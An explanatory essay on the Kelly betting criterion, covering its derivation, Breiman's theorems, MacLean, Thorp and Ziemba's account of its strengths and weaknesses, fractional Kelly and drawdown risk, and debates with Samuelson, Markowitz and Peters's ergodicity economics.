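# MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba on the good and bad properties of Kelly betting

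## The Kelly rule and the paper that assessed it

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much to stake on a favorable bet when many more such bets will follow. Each time, the gambler stakes the share of the bankroll (all the money available for betting) that makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run. The rule is named after John L. Kelly Jr., a Bell Labs researcher who published it in 1956. Card counters, racetrack syndicates and hedge funds have used it since.

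In 2010 Leonard MacLean, Edward Thorp and William Ziemba assessed the rule in *Long-term Capital Growth*, a seven-page paper in the journal *Quantitative Finance*. It set out the strengths and weaknesses of the full rule and of fractional Kelly betting, in which the gambler stakes a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as half, and keeps the rest in cash. Their ten-page companion piece, *Good and Bad Properties of the Kelly Criterion* (2011), summarized the same strengths and weaknesses. It appeared as a chapter in *The Kelly Capital Growth Investment Criterion*, a large volume of classic and new papers that they edited.

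The list of bad properties carries some extra weight because it comes from people who like the Kelly rule and have used it. Thorp is a mathematician and hedge fund manager. World Scientific, the volume's publisher, describes his *Beat the Dealer* (1962) as the first book to prove mathematically that card counting could beat blackjack. He learned of Kelly's paper in November 1960 from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had refereed it. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (1997), Thorp counted his own card play as the rule's first practical application and wrote that it had since helped him place bets totaling $80 billion in the securities markets over thirty years. Ziemba taught financial modeling at the University of British Columbia, advised investment firms and bet on horses with a Kelly system. MacLean, who held a chair in business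 at Dalhousie University in Halifax, worked on stochastic optimization, the mathematics of choosing well when chance affects the result.

### Expected value and the St. Petersburg game

The oldest measure of a gamble's worth is its expected value, the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a one in four chance of paying $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $25. Someone who is indifferent between the ticket and $25 is risk neutral.

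Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a problem for this measure in 1713, now known in a simplified form as the St. Petersburg game. A dealer flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, then pays the player $2 if that took one flip, $4 if it took two, $8 if it took three, and so on. Each additional flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible outcome adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A risk-neutral player should pay any price for a single game, although the probability of winning no more than $4 is 3/4, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

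A player who pays such a price lets very improbable prizes outweigh nearly everything that is likely to happen. The general form of this attitude is fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, beats a sure modest good if the outcome is good enough. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism when there is no limit on how valuable outcomes can be. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize then beats the sure good if the prize is worth more than a trillion times as much. Doubting that the dealer could pay does not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hájek and Smithson's point that the expected value stays infinite as long as the player assigns some nonzero probability that the promise will be kept.

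Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave his answer in a Latin paper of 1738. Its English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), starts with a pauper who has a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the pauper would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. The ticket is worth a different amount to each of them, so its value must depend on how useful the money is to its owner. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Adding up these small increases makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth.

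Under this assumption, called log utility, each doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. A person with log utility maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, while a risk-neutral person maximizes expected wealth. Gabriel Cramér had suggested a square-root utility function ten years earlier, which Bernoulli acknowledged.

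If a player values wealth by its logarithm, the St. Petersburg game is worth only a modest amount. Each possible prize is twice the previous one and half as likely. Once the prizes are very large, each doubling adds only a roughly constant amount to the logarithm of the player's wealth, so the halving probabilities keep the expected logarithm finite. For someone who has $100, the right to play is worth about $7.90. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected logarithm is infinite too.

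Bernoulli also argued that even a fair game leaves gamblers worse off. Suppose two players have 100 ducats each and both stake 50 on an even chance. Each will end with 50 or 150, which on the logarithmic scale is worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so each is about 13 ducats worse off for playing. A player who starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet gives up only about 6, because the harm depends on the share of the fortune at risk. Bernoulli wrote that "a man who risks his entire fortune acts like a simpleton", whatever he stands to gain. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite prize can make up for the risk of losing everything.

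### From logarithms to a stake

Kelly (1956) arrived at the same logarithm without a theory of what money is worth. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, he imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. If the results always arrive correctly, the gambler stakes everything on each game and doubles his capital each time. If they are sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing it will almost certainly go broke. Kelly instead asked what fixed fraction of his capital the gambler should stake to make it grow fastest.

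Take a bet that wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. It pays b to 1, meaning that each dollar staked brings a profit of b dollars on a win and vanishes on a loss. The gambler stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll every time. A win then multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets, w of them wins, a starting bankroll of W₀ has become

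Wₙ = W₀ (1 + bf)ʷ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʷ

The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the growth rate, the average change in the logarithm of wealth per bet:

(1/n) log(Wₙ/W₀) = (w/n) log(1 + bf) + ((n − w)/n) log(1 − f)

At this point the law of large numbers comes in. Over a long run of independent bets the proportion of wins, w/n, settles down to p, so the growth rate settles down to

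g(f) = p log(1 + bf) + q log(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in log wealth from a single bet, which is why maximizing expected log wealth one bet at a time and maximizing long-run growth come to the same thing. The slope of g is pb/(1 + bf) − q/(1 − f). Setting it to zero and solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f* = (bp − q)/b = p − q/b

The numerator, bp − q, is the expected profit per unit staked, which gamblers call the edge. The denominator, b, is the odds, so the formula is usually summarized as edge divided by odds. When the edge is zero or negative, the stake is zero.

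Dividing the edge by the odds makes the Kelly stake much smaller for long shots. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists bets that all have an edge of 14%. At even money, with a 57% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 14% of the bankroll; at 5 to 1, with a 19% chance, it is 2.8%. In certain lotto games, a player who picks unpopular numbers can have an edge of 82.7%, far better than anything in a casino. But the Kelly stake is only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth, because nearly all of the edge comes from prizes the player will almost never win.

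Kelly justified the logarithm without assuming anything about the value of money. Wealth in repeated bets is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. The argument depends on reinvestment, as Kelly showed with a counterexample. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to bet his winnings, his gains add up instead of multiplying. The law of large numbers then applies to the dollars directly, and he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected value. Kelly's case for the rule also concerned a game with no end, and he conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against being rich.

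### A coin that wins 60% of the time

For an even-money bet on heads with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, b = 1, the edge is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll. At that stake, the growth rate is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 2.0% a bet. The table compares this with other stakes, starting from a $1 bankroll.

| Stake on each flip | Long-run growth per bet | Median bankroll after 100 bets | Mean bankroll after 100 bets |
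|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | ruin at the first loss | $0 | $83 million |

The 40% line tends to surprise people because every bet is favorable. Five typical flips bring three wins and two losses. The gambler who stakes 20% multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 three times and by 0.8 twice, and finishes about 11% up. The gambler who stakes 40% multiplies it by 1.4 three times and by 0.6 twice, and finishes about 1% down. Doubling the Kelly stake eliminates roughly all of the growth in other games too. In *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, Ziemba and MacLean model a successful blackjack player as having a 51% chance of winning an even-money bet. The Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll, and staking 4% reduces growth to about zero.

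The mean, by contrast, rises with every increase in the stake and is highest for the gambler who bets everything, at 1.2ⁿ times the starting bankroll after n flips. After ten flips that mean is $6.19, which comes entirely from a 0.6% chance of holding $1,024, because a single loss leaves nothing. A risk-neutral gambler has to prefer this policy at every flip, even though the chance of ending with any money shrinks as the game gets longer.

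### Breiman's theorems

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also divided their money in a fixed way. He left open whether a gambler who changed the stakes with time or with past results might do better. Leo Breiman, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered that question in 1961.

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman proved that with probability one the Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds that of any essentially different bettor by a factor that grows without limit. A rival's strategy is essentially different if the amounts by which its expected log growth falls short of Kelly's at each bet add up to infinity over the whole game. A rival who always stakes 19% of the bankroll on the 60% coin meets this condition, but one who bets wildly a hundred times, avoids ruin, and then switches to Kelly's 20% does not.

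He also showed that in the long run the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most one. This holds even for rivals whose mean bankroll is far higher. On the 60% coin, a gambler who stakes everything on each flip has a mean bankroll after 100 flips more than a million times that of a Kelly bettor. But if the two bet on the same flips, the mean ratio of their bankrolls is exactly one, because the all-in gambler has money left only after winning every flip, and those wins also make the Kelly bettor rich. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up ahead in a long enough game, but denied that this makes the strategy best for everybody.

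Breiman's other main theorem concerns the expected number of bets needed to reach a target fortune. As the target grows without limit, this number becomes smaller under Kelly betting than under any other strategy. For smaller targets, another strategy may need fewer bets on average, but the difference never exceeds a fixed bound that is the same for all strategies and targets. The proofs assume that the gambler knows the probabilities, can divide money into any amount, and plays the same favorable game repeatedly with independent results. Paul Algoet and Thomas Cover later extended the growth result to markets in which returns can depend on past returns in any way.

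It is harder to find the strategy that reaches a fixed, finite target in the least expected time, and Breiman could not do so even for a simple biased coin. He conjectured that the gambler should make Kelly bets until the bankroll passes some threshold, and from then on stake just enough to reach the target with one win. Fifty years later, Hayes (2011) gave a counterexample in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*.

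## What the authors count as good and bad in Kelly betting

MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba base their case for Kelly betting mainly on two advantages that Breiman proved, fast long-run growth and quick progress toward very large targets. Ziemba adds that it gives the highest median wealth. With the 60% coin, for example, the middle result of 100 flips is 60 wins, and a 20% stake grows fastest when exactly 60% of flips win, so any other fixed stake gives a lower median. This holds only over many bets. On a single flip, a win is more likely than a loss, so staking everything gives the highest median.

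A Kelly bettor who never borrows also cannot go broke, because the Kelly stake is less than the whole bankroll whenever the bet might lose. Money has a smallest unit, but Ziemba points out that a bettor who rounds stakes down always keeps at least one unit. This guarantee is weak, since it still allows a fall from $1 million to $1.

The rule also requires little information. The bettor needs to know only the current bankroll and the odds and probabilities of the present bet, not past results or the number of bets to come. With log utility, this holds even if returns in one period depend on earlier ones. A gambler who wants to reach a fixed sum by a fixed date has a harder problem. Thorp gives the extreme case of trying to turn $1 into $1,024 within ten even-money bets. The gambler can succeed only by staking everything every time, so a Kelly bettor has no chance.

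Kelly betting's advantage in growth can take a very long time to show. Thorp compared two blackjack players who bet on the same hands with a 51% chance of winning, one staking the Kelly amount of 2% of their bankroll and the other 1%. After 10,000 hands, the Kelly player has only about a 69% chance of being ahead. It takes 160,000 hands to raise that chance to 98%.

### Large stakes and "essentially zero" risk aversion

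MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba complain mainly that Kelly stakes can be enormous. On an even-money bet with a 99% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 98% of the bankroll. In the 1980s Clark and Ziemba traded on the tendency of small companies' shares to do well around the new year. The full Kelly stake was close to 75% of their wealth, and they staked a quarter of that. When several investments are available, the rule puts most of the money into the best few. Ziemba sees this pattern in George Soros's fund, which in September 2008 had half of its reported shareholdings in the oil company Petrobras. He concedes that the evidence that Soros is a Kelly bettor is circumstantial.

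Ziemba, both alone and with MacLean, attributes the large stakes to log utility's "essentially zero" risk aversion. Risk aversion here means the Arrow–Pratt index of absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as wealth w rises. For log utility, u′ is 1/w and u″ is −1/w², so the index is 1/w, or one millionth for a person with $1 million.

But the index is one millionth per dollar, so its size depends on the unit of money. If the same person counts wealth in millions of dollars, the index is 1, although their attitude to risk has not changed. The argument would also apply to half Kelly betting, which the authors recommend as the safer choice. Half Kelly corresponds approximately to the utility function −1/w, which has an absolute index of 2/w, and this is also close to zero for a millionaire.

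A small absolute index does matter for bets of a fixed dollar size. A millionaire with log utility would pay only about 50 cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. But Kelly bettors stake shares of their wealth, and the relative index, which is the absolute index times wealth w, is a better measure for such bets. At every level of wealth, it equals 0 for a risk-neutral person, 1 for log utility, and 2 for the utility function −1/w. A person with a relative index of 1 would give up 0.5% of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it, and 13% to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing half.

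An investor with log utility is averse to risk, though perhaps less so than most investors. Ziemba reports that Samuelson thought the utility function −1/w fitted market data better, and agrees that half Kelly is a sensible compromise in practice.

### Seven hundred favorable bets

In 1986, Ziemba and Donald Hausch simulated full and half Kelly betting. Each simulated gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, all with an edge of 14%, at odds that varied at random between even money and 5 to 1. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

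| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Highest final wealth | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs that lost at least half | 84 | 10 |
| Runs that did not finish ahead | 130 | 46 |
| Runs that finished above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Most full Kelly bettors did very well, and about one in six multiplied their money more than a hundredfold. But about 8% lost at least half their money, compared with 1% of half Kelly bettors, and the unluckiest lost 98% despite making 700 favorable bets. Samuelson cited the possibility of such losses in arguing against the rule. Half Kelly bettors' median result, converted to a growth rate per bet, was about 73% of full Kelly's, so they gave up less growth than the medians alone might suggest.

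MacLean, Thorp, Yonggan Zhao and Ziemba later reran the model 2,000 times, and Ziemba reports the results. Full Kelly bettors finished with anything from $4 to $319 million. Their mean was $524,195, about 30% of which came from the luckiest run. Among bettors who staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, none lost half their money and 98% finished ahead, but the most successful ended with only $27,067.

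### The chance of ever falling to half

When bets are small and frequent, a formula gives the chance of a large loss. Thorp considers an investment with expected return m and variance s² per year. The investor keeps a fraction f of wealth in it, adjusting the holding continuously, and leaves the rest in cash, which for simplicity earns nothing. Wealth then has the growth rate

g = mf − s²f²/2

The subtracted term is the cost of volatility, which also cancels the growth of a gambler who stakes 40% on the 60% coin. The growth rate is highest at f* = m/s², which is the Kelly stake. The logarithm of wealth also fluctuates around its trend, with a variance of v = s²f² per year. For an investor who stakes a fraction c of the Kelly amount, f = cm/s², and substituting this gives

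2g/v = 2/c − 1

Call this number a, and suppose that c is below 2, so that a is positive. If W is wealth as a multiple of its starting value, the expected value of W^(−a) stays at 1 forever. Growth pulls it down and volatility pushes it up, and this choice of a makes the two cancel exactly. Now pick a level x below 1. Either wealth falls to x at some point, when W^(−a) equals x^(−a), or it never does and grows without limit, so that W^(−a) shrinks to zero. For the expected value to remain 1, the probability of the fall multiplied by x^(−a) must equal 1. Therefore

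Probability of ever falling to x = x^(2/c − 1)

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth is 50%, and the chance of ever falling to a tenth is 10%. At half Kelly the exponent is 3, and these chances drop to 12.5% and 0.1%. The table also gives the chance of doubling the starting wealth before halving it, from a related formula.

| Stake as a multiple of Kelly | Growth as a share of the maximum | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of doubling before halving |
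|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The 50% for full Kelly is far above the 8% of simulated bettors who finished at half or less, mainly because many who fall that far recover. The recovery can be slow. By Thorp's formulas, a full Kelly investor with an expected growth rate of 10% a year has to wait 80 years to have a 98% chance of being ahead of the starting point. On the same investment, a half Kelly investor waits about 36 years. (Thorp gives 26.7, which overlooks half Kelly's slower growth.)

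The loss formula concerns falls below *starting* wealth. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) calls such a fall a drawdown, but the word more often means a fall from an earlier peak, which is far more likely. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) uses the peak definition and considers a gambler who makes 252 even-money bets, each with a 99% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 98% of the bankroll, so a single loss wipes out 98% of the gambler's current wealth. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99²⁵², or 92%, but the chance of ever falling to 2% of the starting bankroll is only a little over 1%, because that requires a loss on the first bet or several losses close together early on.

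Someone who keeps betting forever will almost certainly see their bankroll fall by half from a peak at some point, even at half Kelly, because a large enough run of losses can follow any new peak. Such a fall may be upsetting even to a bettor who is far ahead overall, such as one who started with $1,000 and has just dropped from $1 million to $500,000.

### Betting too much

Staking one and a half times the Kelly amount gives the same growth as staking half of it, but the chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth is 79% with the larger stake and 12.5% with the smaller one. Staking more than the Kelly amount lowers growth and increases risk, so MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba treat full Kelly as an upper limit.

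Ziemba and MacLean illustrate the danger with a simulation of investors who divide their money between American shares and cash for 40 years. Shares return 10.2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20.3%, and cash returns 3.9%. The Kelly holding is the difference in returns divided by the variance, 0.063/0.203², so the investor puts 153% of wealth into shares and borrows the extra 53%. (The chapter prints this formula with the standard deviation in place of the variance, which would give only 31%.)

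The investors started with $1,000 and adjusted their holdings once a year. Of those at about half Kelly, who held 80% in shares and did not borrow, only 4 out of 3,000 finished with $1,000 or less. Of those who borrowed to invest at 1.57 times Kelly, 1,125 did, and 816 of them had at most $50 left or were in debt. The worst finished more than $100 million in debt. Borrowing also made enormous gains more likely. About 25% of the investors who borrowed multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, compared with 4% of those at half Kelly. But only 46% multiplied it more than tenfold, compared with 76% at half Kelly.

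The worst run at 78% of Kelly also ended in debt. The formula used here for the Kelly holding assumes that investors adjust continuously, so they can cut their holdings as prices fall. The simulated investors have to wait until the end of the year, and a normal distribution of returns has no lower limit, so if they borrow at all, they might lose more than they own.

### Errors in the estimates

A bettor can easily stake too much by accident. The Kelly stake m/s² is proportional to the expected return m, so an investor who believes that m is twice its true value will stake twice the correct amount and get no growth. A half Kelly investor, who stakes half the calculated amount, would have staked the correct amount. If the true return is instead one and a half times the estimate, the half Kelly investor misses 44% of the possible growth, but their wealth still grows faster than planned. Because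 staking too much does more harm than staking too little, Thorp advises staking less than the formula gives whenever the estimate is uncertain.

Thorp also expects most errors in estimating an edge to be overestimates. A betting system's good record on past data may be partly luck, and a system that really works attracts competitors who reduce its profits. Even in blackjack, where the probabilities can in principle be calculated, tired players make mistakes.

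In a 1993 study, Vijay Chopra and Ziemba measured how much different errors matter when investors choose a portfolio. For typical investors, errors in expected returns, variances and covariances (how returns on different assets move together) mattered in a ratio of about 20 to 2 to 1. For investors with log utility, the ratio was about 100 to 3 to 1. This is partly because an investor with relative risk aversion A holds m/(As²), so a given error in m changes the holding of a log investor (A = 1) twice as much as that of an investor with A = 2.

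Small changes in the inputs can therefore change the size of the Kelly bet a great deal. In Thorp's example, shares return 11% a year with a standard deviation of 15%. If the investor can borrow at 6%, the Kelly holding is 222% of wealth, and at 8% it is 133%. Thorp also describes a Kelly portfolio that his colleague Art Quaife calculated for a company from 63 months of data during a long bull market. With no limit on borrowing, the company would have borrowed $19 for every dollar it owned. Thorp called that portfolio foolish and recommended one that borrowed $1 for every dollar owned.

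### How large a fraction to bet

The investor Mohnish Pabrai put 10% of his money into a company called Stewart Enterprises. Ziemba quotes estimates that the investment had an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If it can at most double, the Kelly stake is 97.5% of wealth. Half of that is 48.75%, although Ziemba, writing both alone and with MacLean, gives 38.75%.

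For a bet this large, the rule that half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth no longer holds. Half Kelly keeps about 61% here, and Pabrai's 10% stake keeps only about 15%. But the full Kelly stake of 97.5% assumes that Pabrai had nothing else to invest in and that the probabilities were right. If the chances of losing everything and of breaking even were each 10%, staking half the original Kelly amount would do better in the long run than staking all of it. Ziemba thinks a stake far below 97.5% was appropriate, and also mentions the cost of getting into and out of a large position.

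Most people who use fractional Kelly betting choose the fraction by intuition. Thorp found that gamblers and investors tend to settle near one half. In 2004, MacLean, Ziemba and two colleagues proposed that investors instead set a minimum path for their wealth over time, then choose the stakes that make their wealth grow fastest while keeping it above that path with high probability.

Busseti and colleagues let the bettor set a limit on losses directly, for example at most a 10% chance of ever falling 30% below the starting point. They extend the reasoning behind the loss formula to bets of any kind. If the expected value of W^(−λ) after one round is no more than 1, the chance of ever falling below x is less than x^λ. The example limit requires λ = 6.46, which also keeps the chance of ever losing half to about 1%. In the simple continuous case, this means staking about 27% of the Kelly amount.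 When several bets are available at once, their method can also change the mix of bets, whereas fractional Kelly shrinks them all equally. In simulations, wealth grew faster with their method than with fractional Kelly at the same risk of loss.

Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, subtract from the growth rate a penalty proportional to the variance of log wealth per bet. For a coin that wins 75% of the time, the Kelly stake is 50% of the bankroll. With their penalty weight set to 1, the best stake is about 20%. This cuts the growth rate by nearly two fifths, from 0.13 to 0.08 per bet, and the variance by about six sevenths, from about 0.22 to 0.03. The weight of 1 is only an example, though. Every fraction of Kelly is the best stake for some weight, so the bettor has to decide how much growth to give up for lower variance.

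## Whether long-run growth is a reason to bet this way

Paul Samuelson argued against Kelly betting from the 1960s until his last letters to Ziemba in 2008. Ziemba says Samuelson is part of the reason most finance academics and professionals do not recommend the rule. He adds that people took note of Samuelson's objections without knowing what they were. In 2011 the investment firm Fidelity asked Ziemba to explain the objections.

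The main objection is in Samuelson's 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling*, which MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba reprinted in their 2011 volume. Samuelson rejected the belief that, over a long sequence, maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth at each step comes close to maximizing everyone's expected utility. He held that the Kelly stake is right only for people with log utility, however long they play.

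### Three investors and one share

In his letters to Ziemba, Samuelson imagined three investors who differ only in how they value wealth w. Tom's utility is √w, Dick's is log w and Harriet's is −1/w, so Tom minds risk less than Dick, and Harriet minds it more. In every period they can invest in a stock that turns each dollar into $4 or $0.25 with equal chances, and they keep the rest in cash.

An investor who stakes a fraction x multiplies wealth by 1 + 3x if the share rises and by 1 − 0.75x if it falls. Setting the slope of expected utility to zero gives

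(1 + 3x)/(1 − 0.75x) = 4^(1/A)

where A is relative risk aversion, which is 1/2 for Tom, 1 for Dick and 2 for Harriet. Tom therefore stakes everything, Dick stakes 1/2 and Harriet stakes 2/9. The table gives the certainty equivalent of each stake, meaning the sure amount that an investor values exactly as much as the gamble, for each dollar of wealth.

| Stake | Worth to Tom (√w) | Worth to Dick (log w) | Worth to Harriet (−1/w) |
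|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | $1.21 | $1.18 | $1.11 |
| 1/2 | $1.41 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Everything | $1.56 | $1.00 | $0.47 |

If Harriet copies Dick, each dollar becomes $2.50 or $0.625. The average of 1/w is then (0.4 + 1.6)/2 = 1, the same as if she had not bet. With her own stake, each dollar becomes $1.67 or $0.83. The average of 1/w is then 0.9, so the bet is worth 1/0.9, or $1.11, to her.

Harriet and Tom each lose a tenth of their certainty equivalent in every period if they copy Dick. Samuelson said that no amount of repetition would remove these losses. With these utility functions, the certainty equivalents of successive periods multiply, so after ten periods Harriet values her own policy at $2.87 per starting dollar and Dick's still at $1.00. After a hundred periods, the figures are about $37,600 and $1.00.

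Dick will still almost certainly end up richer. His wealth grows by 25% a period in the long run and Harriet's by 18%, and if each keeps their share unchanged for 100 periods, he has a 96% chance of finishing ahead. But Samuelson denied that Harriet wants to finish ahead of Dick.

Her verdict depends on extremely unlikely runs of bad luck. Over 100 periods, more than half of the average of 1/w under Dick's policy comes from runs in which the share falls at least 80 times, and the chance of such a run is about one in two billion. Harriet lets tiny chances of near-total loss outweigh everything else, much as a risk-neutral gambler does with tiny chances of huge gains. Samuelson's argument is valid for anyone who has her utility function, but few people may want to apply it to losses this improbable.

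### Ziemba's defense

Ziemba agrees with Samuelson that Kelly betting maximizes expected utility only for log utility, and says that its supporters never claimed otherwise. The finance scholar Mike Stutzer suggested to him that Samuelson was attacking a conjecture in a 1959 article by Henry Latané, and that later readers had applied the criticism to results that did not depend on that conjecture. Ziemba also agrees that no run of bets is long enough to guarantee the Kelly bettor a larger retirement fund, and cites the heavy losses in his 700-bet simulation.

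Samuelson and Robert Merton also objected that the limit of a bettor's expected utility, as the game gets longer, is not itself the expected utility of anything, so it cannot serve as a standard for choosing. Ziemba answers with David Luenberger's work on preferences over infinite sequences of wealth (1993). Luenberger found that investors who care only about the distant end of the sequence should either maximize expected log wealth or trade it off against the variance of log wealth. Ziemba concedes that this result has little to do with most uses of the rule, which last a long but finite time.

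His practical case for the rule is that it suits people who can make many similar favorable bets. His best example is the Medallion hedge fund, which made thousands of trades lasting three to eight seconds each. He says he taught its manager, Jim Simons, about Kelly betting in 1992. Such a fund makes so many bets so quickly that its growth rate soon becomes fairly predictable. But successful users are a selected group, and their wealth does not bear on Samuelson's claim, which was about whether everyone should want the gamble.

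Ziemba has a stronger case about Tom, who stakes twice the Kelly amount and has a long-run growth rate of zero. He says Tom will eventually go bankrupt, which is not quite right, because this share never becomes worthless. Tom's wealth swings more and more widely around its starting value. By his own utility function, Tom is still better off than Dick.

### Valuing wealth or valuing growth

Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, traced the disagreement to what the investor's utility function measures. Ziemba quotes him as saying that the Kelly rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer if the investor's utility function for the growth rate achieved stays the same regardless of the game's length, but not if the utility function for final wealth does.

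Suppose Harriet applies her utility function to her average growth factor per period. If her wealth after n periods is W times its starting value, that factor is W^(1/n), so she now maximizes the expected value of −W^(−1/n). Her relative risk aversion toward final wealth is then 1 + 1/n, which is 2 for one period, 1.1 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. Her best stake in Samuelson's share rises from 2/9 (about 22%) for one period to 45% for ten, and approaches Dick's 50% as n grows.

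Bad luck affects final wealth much more than the growth rate. If the share rises 45 times in 100 periods instead of 50, Dick's final wealth is 1,024 times smaller, but his growth rate falls only from 25% to 17% a period. Over a longer game, the growth rate becomes almost certain, while final wealth becomes increasingly spread out.

Growth seems a reasonable goal for a fund manager whose clients look at annual returns. It is a stranger goal for someone saving for retirement, because the value of a dollar at retirement should not depend on how many bets came before it. Markowitz thought it fair to say that the Kelly portfolio does better in the long run, but he did not think this meant an investor "with a finite life and imminent consumption needs" should choose it.

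### Peters's coin

The physicist Ole Peters rejects the starting point that Samuelson and Markowitz share, that a gambler should average over possible outcomes. Peters and Adamou set out his approach, called ergodicity economics, in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026). Their standard example is a fair coin that increases a gambler's whole wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails.

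The mean of the two results is 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the starting amount and median wealth is about 0.005 times. Only 14% of gamblers finish ahead. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one in 62,000 gamblers who throw at least 71 heads.

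A Kelly bettor who could choose the stake would risk a quarter of the bankroll on each toss. Wealth would then grow by 0.6% a round in the long run, and median wealth after 100 rounds would be 1.86 times the starting amount. Even so, 31% of such bettors would not be ahead after 100 rounds, and it would take nearly 1,400 rounds for that share to fall to 2%.

Peters calls the mean over many parallel players an ensemble average, and one player's long-run growth rate a time average. A quantity is ergodic if its two averages agree. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic, and Peters argues that a single player should care about the time average, because nobody collects the average result of a crowd. Players who pool their money are an exception. Two gamblers who toss separate coins and split their money equally after every round lose only 0.2% a round, three gain 1.6%, and a very large group gains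 nearly 5%. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Peters puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses an expected value for a lone player, which he says amounts to assuming infinitely many parallel universes.

Peters and Adamou say a lone player should choose the option whose probability of leaving more wealth than any alternative approaches one over time. To find it, they use a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, which they call the ergodicity transformation. Its slope at any level of wealth is inversely proportional to the size of the random fluctuations there. If wealth fluctuates by a fixed number of dollars, the function is a straight line, and the player should maximize expected wealth, like Kelly's gambler who may not reinvest. If wealth fluctuates by a fixed percentage, the function is the logarithm. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters argues that Bernoulli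 had worked out a growth rate without realizing it.

For Peters and Adamou, a utility function describes a player's circumstances instead of the player's tastes. Harriet's −1/w would suit someone whose wealth fluctuated in proportion to the square of its size. Samuelson's share does not make wealth fluctuate that way, so by their rule Harriet should stake half her money, as Dick does.

The forum post *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* objects that Peters implicitly assumes the logarithm when he chooses to maximize a growth rate, since growth is defined by ratios. This objection doesn't apply to Peters and Adamou's rule, because it compares amounts of wealth directly and the logarithm follows from the mathematics. But the rule does assume that only nearly certain results matter, which Samuelson denied.

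### The economists' replies

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in the supplement to *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility requires neither parallel universes nor ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, and the choice between them may be made only once. People weighing possible outcomes always imagine some that never happen, and no one has to receive the average.

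Repetition does not change this, because any finite run of bets can be restated as one bet. A hundred tosses of Peters's coin are equivalent to a single gamble with 101 possible results, one for each number of heads. The single gamble gives the same chances of the same sums, with no time to average over. Doctor and colleagues apply expected utility in this way, to the final outcomes of a whole sequence of choices.

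Peters and Adamou reply that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". If a risk-neutral gambler accepts the coin forever, their wealth will, with probability one, shrink toward nothing. This is true, but it concerns a game that never ends. For any fixed number of rounds, accepting every toss gives the highest expected wealth, which is all a risk-neutral person wants. One can think such a person foolish, as Bernoulli did, without believing they have made a mistake about time.

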